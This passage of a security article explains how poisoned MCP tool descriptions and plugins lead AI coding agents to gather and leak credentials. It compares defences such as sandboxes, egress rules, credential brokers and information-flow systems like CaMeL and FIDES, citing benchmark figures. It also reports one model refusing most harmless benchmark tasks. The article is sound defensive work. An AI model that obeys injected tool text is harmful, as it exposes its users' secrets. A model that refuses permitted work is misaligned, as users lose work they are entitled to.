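Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's explanation that its platform doesn't allow branch names that imitate commit identifiers. AIR replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts, some of which allow such names. GitHub's restriction protects users whose plugins all come from GitHub, but a company that runs its own Git server can't rely on that restriction.

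AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But its technical argument is sound, and the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support it. Even if a marketplace reviews a plugin and records the right identifier, only the agent can check what has reached the user's computer.

### Who should check tool descriptions?

The companies that made the two Plugin4Shell fixes accepted that the agent was responsible for checking. But when Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about poisoned tool descriptions to four organisations, the organisations rejected all five.

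| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP software development kit | A server can change a tool after approval | The application should have tool calls reviewed, because an attacker would control any notice of the change |
| LangChain, first report | Nothing checks that tool information is authentic | The library is supposed to pass on the information exactly as it receives it |
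| LangChain, second report | The library skips checks on the structure of tool inputs | The library works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A tool's schema can change | An attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation calls MCP servers trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Poisoned tool descriptions | Users choose which servers to trust and should vet them like any other outside service |

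Each reply is fairly reasonable on its own. A general-purpose library can't know which servers a particular company trusts, and deepset promised to make the risk clearer in its documentation. The MCP developers are right that a malicious server could fail to announce a change, but the client can still detect the change by checking the text against a stored hash.

Microsoft's reply is harder to reconcile with its own work. Its Incident Response team built the invoice scenario around an approved server that later turns malicious, which AutoGen's documentation assumes won't happen. Trusting a server when it was approved is therefore a poor reason not to check it later.

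Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that each layer passes responsibility to the next and no one accepts it. It would be sensible to divide responsibility according to what each party can know. The framework can detect that a tool description has changed, and the company deploying the agent can decide whether the new text is acceptable. The model provider can make the model less likely to obey instructions that both of them miss. For now, companies that deploy agents should assume that nobody has checked the descriptions and arrange their own review.

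### Guidance from the NSA and OWASP

Two sets of public guidance could help with that review. The NSA published advice in May 2026, mainly for organisations that use MCP for important work. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, has an MCP Top 10 that is still in beta.

The NSA's advice is more useful for managing a whole collection of tools. It recommends that organisations choose actively maintained MCP projects, apply their strictest code audit, and run servers locally where possible. It also recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with its version and patch history, and regularly scanning networks for unauthorised servers. These scans might find a server that malware added, but they could miss one that runs only inside a developer's computer and never opens a network port.

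OWASP's MCP Top 10 deals more directly with poisoned manifests, listing tool poisoning separately from attacks on the software supply chain. Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* summarises the advice as treating all tool descriptions and outputs as untrusted input, inspecting the agent's behaviour as it runs, and signing manifests. According to Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026), OWASP's separate list for agent skills includes untrusted external instructions, the weakness that AIR's test skill exploited.

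The NSA recommends digital signatures on the messages that pass between agents and servers, to reveal tampering in transit. OWASP's controls, as LatticeFlow AI lists them, call for signatures on tool schemas and manifests, and the agent checks these signatures before it uses the tool. OWASP's approach suits poisoned descriptions better, because a malicious server can correctly sign a message that contains malicious text. A manifest signature helps if it comes from the company's own reviewer, but if only the publisher signs, a dishonest publisher can sign the poisoned version too.

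Signing manifests is also difficult in practice. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a security vendor's commentary on another OWASP document, lists it as a remaining challenge. A company that can't yet manage signatures can start by storing hashes of the descriptions its reviewers have approved, which doesn't require the publishers' cooperation.

Nordic APIs' summary recommends proxies that monitor for unusual behaviour while the agent runs, but the NSA warns that proxies designed for MCP are still immature and should be used with caution, especially with sensitive data. A proxy that reads every tool call also handles any secrets in those calls, so a company should review it at least as strictly as the tools it monitors.

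## Permission and egress controls that keep secrets from leaving

Training and manifest review make an agent less likely to obey a false incident-response procedure, but they can't reduce the chance to zero, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 18 models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, at 0.4%. If a company's agents encounter poisoned tool descriptions 500 times, and each attack has an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.996^500, or about 86.5%.

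The calculation is only an illustration. The 0.4% comes from two successes in 465 runs on a test set of known techniques. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.5%, which puts the chance of at least one success anywhere from 23% to nearly 100%. Real exposures are also unlikely to be independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated all their tests, 93.5% of the results stayed the same, so success seems to depend more on the particular attack, model and framework than on luck.

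A company can't know in advance which text will deceive the model, so it needs limits that hold even after an attacker has succeeded. Software outside the model has to enforce them. Permissions limit what an agent can read or do, and egress controls limit where it can send data. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a good way to test these limits, which is to insert the malicious tool call directly, as if the attacker had already deceived the model.

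### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

An agent can't leak a secret it can't obtain. In the log-viewer example, the agent needs only logs and perhaps some source code to find out why a job failed. The developer could run it in a separate account or container that holds a copy of the project and no keys. If the agent then followed the false procedure, it would look for files that aren't there. It could still leak the logs, the source code and any password left in the project.

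Some tasks need a credential. If the agent has to fetch logs from the company's own system, the company can issue a token that expires after fifteen minutes and only allows reading one job's logs. A thief could only read those logs for a few minutes. The short lifetime stops a thief who tries to use the token later, like the group that used GitHub tokens from the Nx compromise. It helps less against an attacker who tries stolen credentials quickly, as the Paperclip attacker did, so the narrow scope matters more in that case.

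A broker goes further: it is a separate program that stores the credential and never gives it to the agent. It checks each request against fixed rules, performs the permitted action and returns only the result. Inventive HQ describes a proxy of this kind for Claude Code that checks Git operations without exposing the credentials. If the developer's agent used a broker to fetch logs, it couldn't pass the log system's key to the log viewer, because the key would never enter its context.

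A deceived agent can still misuse the broker. If the broker will push code to any repository, the agent can use it to push private code to the attacker's. The broker's rules therefore have to cover the target of each action as well as its type. The broker also has to run under an account that the agent can't use, or the agent could read the stored secrets directly.

### Isolating files and processes

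A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files a program can open and which addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies these limits to every process a shell command starts. It can therefore stop a collector like Paperclip's from leaking secrets if it blocks access to either the secrets or the address the collector sends them to.

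The log-viewer attack doesn't need the shell, though. The agent opens the files with its own file tool and sends them through an MCP tool. Anthropic explains that the sandbox for shell commands covers neither built-in tools nor MCP servers. To put them all behind one boundary, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox program. Even then, the agent could read whatever the user had put inside that boundary and send it wherever the network settings allowed.

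File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, while an agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and regain the network. But Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* goes too far in claiming that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection, because sandboxing doesn't isolate an attack that runs through an MCP tool outside the sandbox.

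Isolation matters most for add-ons that run inside the agent's own process. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* tested five models with 406 adversarial tasks on OpenClaw and two related platforms. Malicious plugins, which run with the agent's full privileges, succeeded every time on the platforms without hardening, whichever model the agent used.

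A hardened platform, SeClaw, cut the overall attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. Part of this improvement came from removing features, including the loader for plugins that come with skills. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22% on every platform, so SeClaw made almost no difference. Hardening may therefore help most when the model is easy to fool, but 22% is still far too high for an agent that can reach live credentials.

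### Controlling what leaves

The safest network rule is to block all outbound traffic except what a task needs. This would stop a collector from sending secrets to an unknown server. But the log viewer is an outside service that the developer wants to use, so its address has to be on the allowlist. The agent can then send the bundle of secrets to the attacker without breaking the rule. The same is true in Microsoft's finance scenario.

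Popular services that accept uploads cause a similar problem. The Nx malware, for example, uploaded secrets to GitHub. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can still put sensitive data in a plausible message.

A better rule would name the permitted account and operation, such as uploads to the company's own repositories. The network filter has to read the request to enforce this rule, but many filters check only the domain. According to Anthropic's October 2025 documentation, Claude Code's filter restricts domains and doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic, although a company can supply its own proxy with stricter rules. For the log viewer, such a proxy could accept a job name and a date and reject the extra parameter for case details. Secrets could still leak through any field that accepts free text.

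Data loss prevention software searches outgoing text for known secrets or for strings in a recognisable format, such as a private key. It would probably catch the log-viewer bundle if the agent copied the keys unchanged. It could miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, or business information that the agent has summarised.

Inspection also fails when the text doesn't contain a secret yet. The malicious code in Sidot's pipeline, for example, would collect secrets only when somebody ran it. Sidot therefore prefers a control that tracks where a request came from.

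Volume limits can stop an agent from sending out a whole database or code repository, but they are weak protection for credentials. An attacker may need only one access key, and that key may be just 40 characters long. A limit of 200 characters per parameter would block the log viewer's bundle but still let the key through.

### How information-flow control works

Sidot's proposal resembles information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. The system attaches labels to each piece of data and checks them before every action. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

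When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter labels. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text derived from both.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, applies this to agents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on Willison's own 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. It works as follows:

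1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores what the tools return in variables. The privileged model never reads their contents.
3. If the plan needs a detail from untrusted text, such as an email address, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls its capabilities, and passes the tags on to anything derived from it.
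5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. An attacker who wrote that email can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads the email. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. But the address carries the email's tag, so unless it is already trusted, the interpreter asks before sending the reminder. Willison's original design lacked this check.

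FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no, so that the answer can't carry an instruction. If the planner reads the contents directly, the conversation takes on the stricter label, and the policy then blocks consequential actions such as sending money.

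*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to agents that remember earlier requests. SPA writes a complete plan and checks all of it before any tool runs. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s), where C(s) is the data's confidentiality, C(d) is the highest confidentiality the destination may receive, I(s) is the data's trustworthiness, and I(d) is the lowest trustworthiness the destination accepts. SPA saves results with their confidentiality and trust labels, so a malicious invoice stored on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday. If a plan fails the check, SPA stops and doesn't ask the model for another.

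### When untrusted text asks for a secret

How CaMeL and FIDES handle a false incident-response procedure depends on where the attacker puts it. If it is in a log entry, CaMeL's planner never reads it and FIDES hides it in a variable, so the agent has no reason to open a file of secrets.

A false procedure in the log viewer's manifest is more dangerous, because CaMeL and FIDES both treat tool descriptions as trustworthy. The planner reads the procedure before it writes the plan, so the plan itself might open the secrets and pass them to the log viewer. The plan then no longer protects the secrets, and only the confidentiality check can stop the leak.

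Suppose the company has labelled a cloud key so that only the developer and the cloud provider may read it. The developer and the log viewer's maker may both read the job's details. If the agent bundles the key with those details, only the developer may read the bundle. The policy therefore blocks the call that would send the bundle to the log viewer's maker, even if the agent has summarised it or labelled it as evidence.

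This works only if somebody has labelled the key correctly and the company, not the manifest, decides what the log viewer may receive. Costa and colleagues note that a confidentiality rule limits the effect of an injection but doesn't prevent it. That limit is the most important part of the design for a company worried about stolen secrets.

SPA also has a mode that protects the planner from poisoned manifests. A model first writes descriptions of the tools it would need, using only the user's request, and the planner works from those descriptions. The system matches them to the installed tools after the plan is complete.

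### Security results and lost usefulness

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. However, the protection greatly reduced the share of harmless tasks completed, as the table shows for each set-up.

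| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the usefulness that the policies removed, and a better model recovered more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16. The travel results are encouraging for companies that mainly want to protect secrets, because many travel tools only had to satisfy the confidentiality rule and the ordinary agent did about as well with policies as without them.

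*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues applied CaMeL to teams of agents and found a larger drop in task performance. On a benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

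On Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its low attack success rate may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies, so their results don't measure the check that would protect the cloud key.

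The results for SPA show that strict rules can have serious drawbacks. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and ran 949 attacks on each version.

| Version of SPA | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Plan first, with label checks | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, no label checks | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, with label checks | 0.0% | 6.7% |

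The label checks stopped the last four attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Most of the loss came from the integrity rule, which rejects any plan that uses untrusted data in a sensitive action. A typical case is paying an invoice, where the account number comes from outside. When SPA hid the tool descriptions, about three quarters of runs failed because it couldn't match the imagined tools to real ones. The attackers in this test put their text in tool outputs, so the 0.0% doesn't show how well hiding the descriptions protects against a poisoned manifest.

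Some ways of enforcing the rules may disrupt tasks less. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, or raising the trust level of a single value once it passes a specific check. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that searches for a permitted alternative after it blocks a call, so a violation doesn't have to end the task.

### Gaps in information-flow control

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request and also emailed the data to an outside address.

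The researchers fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data that keeps its labels. After the fix, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, and completion on the professional tasks fell by only another 3.2 points. A company whose main agent hands the log viewer to a helper agent would need the same separation.

Programs that run outside the agent's tool layer are a larger gap. The interpreter can label a file that the agent opens with a tool, but it can't label what a separate collector reads through the operating system. Only a sandbox or network rule can stop that collector. But a sandbox can't distinguish a job name from a key in a permitted call to the log viewer, so companies need both kinds of control.

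Some information can also leak indirectly. FIDES tracks data as it moves from one place to another, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about what it has read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further holes in CaMeL's defences, found partly through the paper's formal analysis of information flow.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that approval fatigue is a risk. Broad labels can also make a policy ineffective. If a company names GitHub as a permitted reader of its source code, the policy may allow an upload to a public repository. The policy has to name the people who can read that repository, rather than GitHub itself.

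### Network defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Few individual developers will set up information-flow control, so their coding agents' default settings matter a great deal. These defaults differ clearly between the two most prominent agents, according to the vendors' documentation.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Network access for shell commands | The user's own access; with the sandbox on, each new domain needs approval | Off |
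| Access to files | With the sandbox on, commands can read widely but write only to the project | Usually limited to the current workspace |

OpenAI has chosen the safer network default. A collector that Codex launched under these settings couldn't contact its server unless somebody approved it. But OpenAI describes the sandbox as a limit on commands the model generates, so a company shouldn't assume the sandbox also covers calls to a connected MCP server such as the log viewer.

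Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read anything in the user's home directory, according to makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*. Anthropic's documentation supports this, but another third-party guide, from Inventive HQ, states that only the project folder is accessible by default. OpenAI's Codex lets users make particular files unreadable without losing the ability to edit the project.

Both companies' agents can ask for more access, which brings back approval fatigue. When Claude Code requests access to a new domain, the user can allow it once or permanently. Codex has a full-access mode that turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The planted file in the Downloads folder took advantage of this, so an administrator should control these settings too.

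OpenAI's published settings for its own staff require Codex to stay inside the sandbox, let it connect to expected destinations, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. They also let a reviewer agent handle some approvals, which reduces the number of prompts but makes those decisions depend on a model again.

### Microsoft's recommended controls

Microsoft recommends controls for each stage of its finance scenario. It sells the products involved and gives no test results for them, so the last column is an assessment of what each control could do, not a measurement.

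| Stage | Microsoft's recommendation | Likely effect in the invoice scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the server | Keep an allowlist of publishers and enable only the tools an agent needs | Little, because the company had approved this server |
| Changing the description | Scan it with Prompt Shields and review it like a change to the system prompt | A reviewer could notice the request for thirty invoices |
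| Sending the data | Inspect the parameters with Purview and require human approval for high-impact actions | Purview could block the summary if it recognised the data as sensitive |
| Investigating afterwards | Combine the logs in Sentinel and look for new destinations or unusual requests | The destination was familiar, but the extra parameter was not |

Microsoft also recommends giving each agent its own identity and access rules. In the scenario, the agent uses the analyst's permissions, which cover far more than a bank-detail check requires. An identity that could read the supplier list but not the unpaid invoices would have stopped the theft by keeping the agent from collecting the invoices, even if it was misled about fraud checks. This is the same principle as a narrow credential, and a company could apply it with other vendors' products.

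Microsoft says an agent with few permissions can still do harm if it acts with too much autonomy. It advises limiting both permissions and autonomy, which it calls "least agency".

### Detecting a leak and recovering

A company can detect some thefts with decoy credentials. It plants a fake key that no legitimate task uses and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If the log viewer's maker stole the decoy along with the real keys and tried them all, the alarm would reveal the theft. Using a different decoy on each computer would also show which computer the keys were stolen from. But the alarm goes off only after the data has left, and only if the thief tries the decoy.

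The network filter can also search outgoing traffic for the decoy's exact value. A match is almost certainly a leak, because the agent has no legitimate reason to send the decoy, so the filter can block the call immediately. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this kind of monitoring for live systems. In the tests on OpenClaw and related platforms, the researchers looked for their decoys in nine places, including the agent's replies, saved memory and log files. Companies should also search beyond network traffic, because a secret in a log file may leak later.

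Egress logs help establish what was sent and when. A useful entry records the destination, tool, time and size of the request, but not the value of any secret. The log-viewer attack would appear as a call to a familiar address with an unusually long parameter. The company should store these logs where the agent can't alter them.

If a leak seems likely, the company should first stop the agent, disconnect the tool and preserve the logs. It should then revoke every credential that the agent or its programs could have reached, including any that don't appear in the agent's log.

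Replacement keys should stay off the affected computer until somebody has removed the malicious tool and checked the agent's settings for leftovers such as the SANDWORM_MODE server. The company also has to check how the stolen credentials were used, since an intruder may have created new accounts or keys that keep working after the company revokes the stolen ones.
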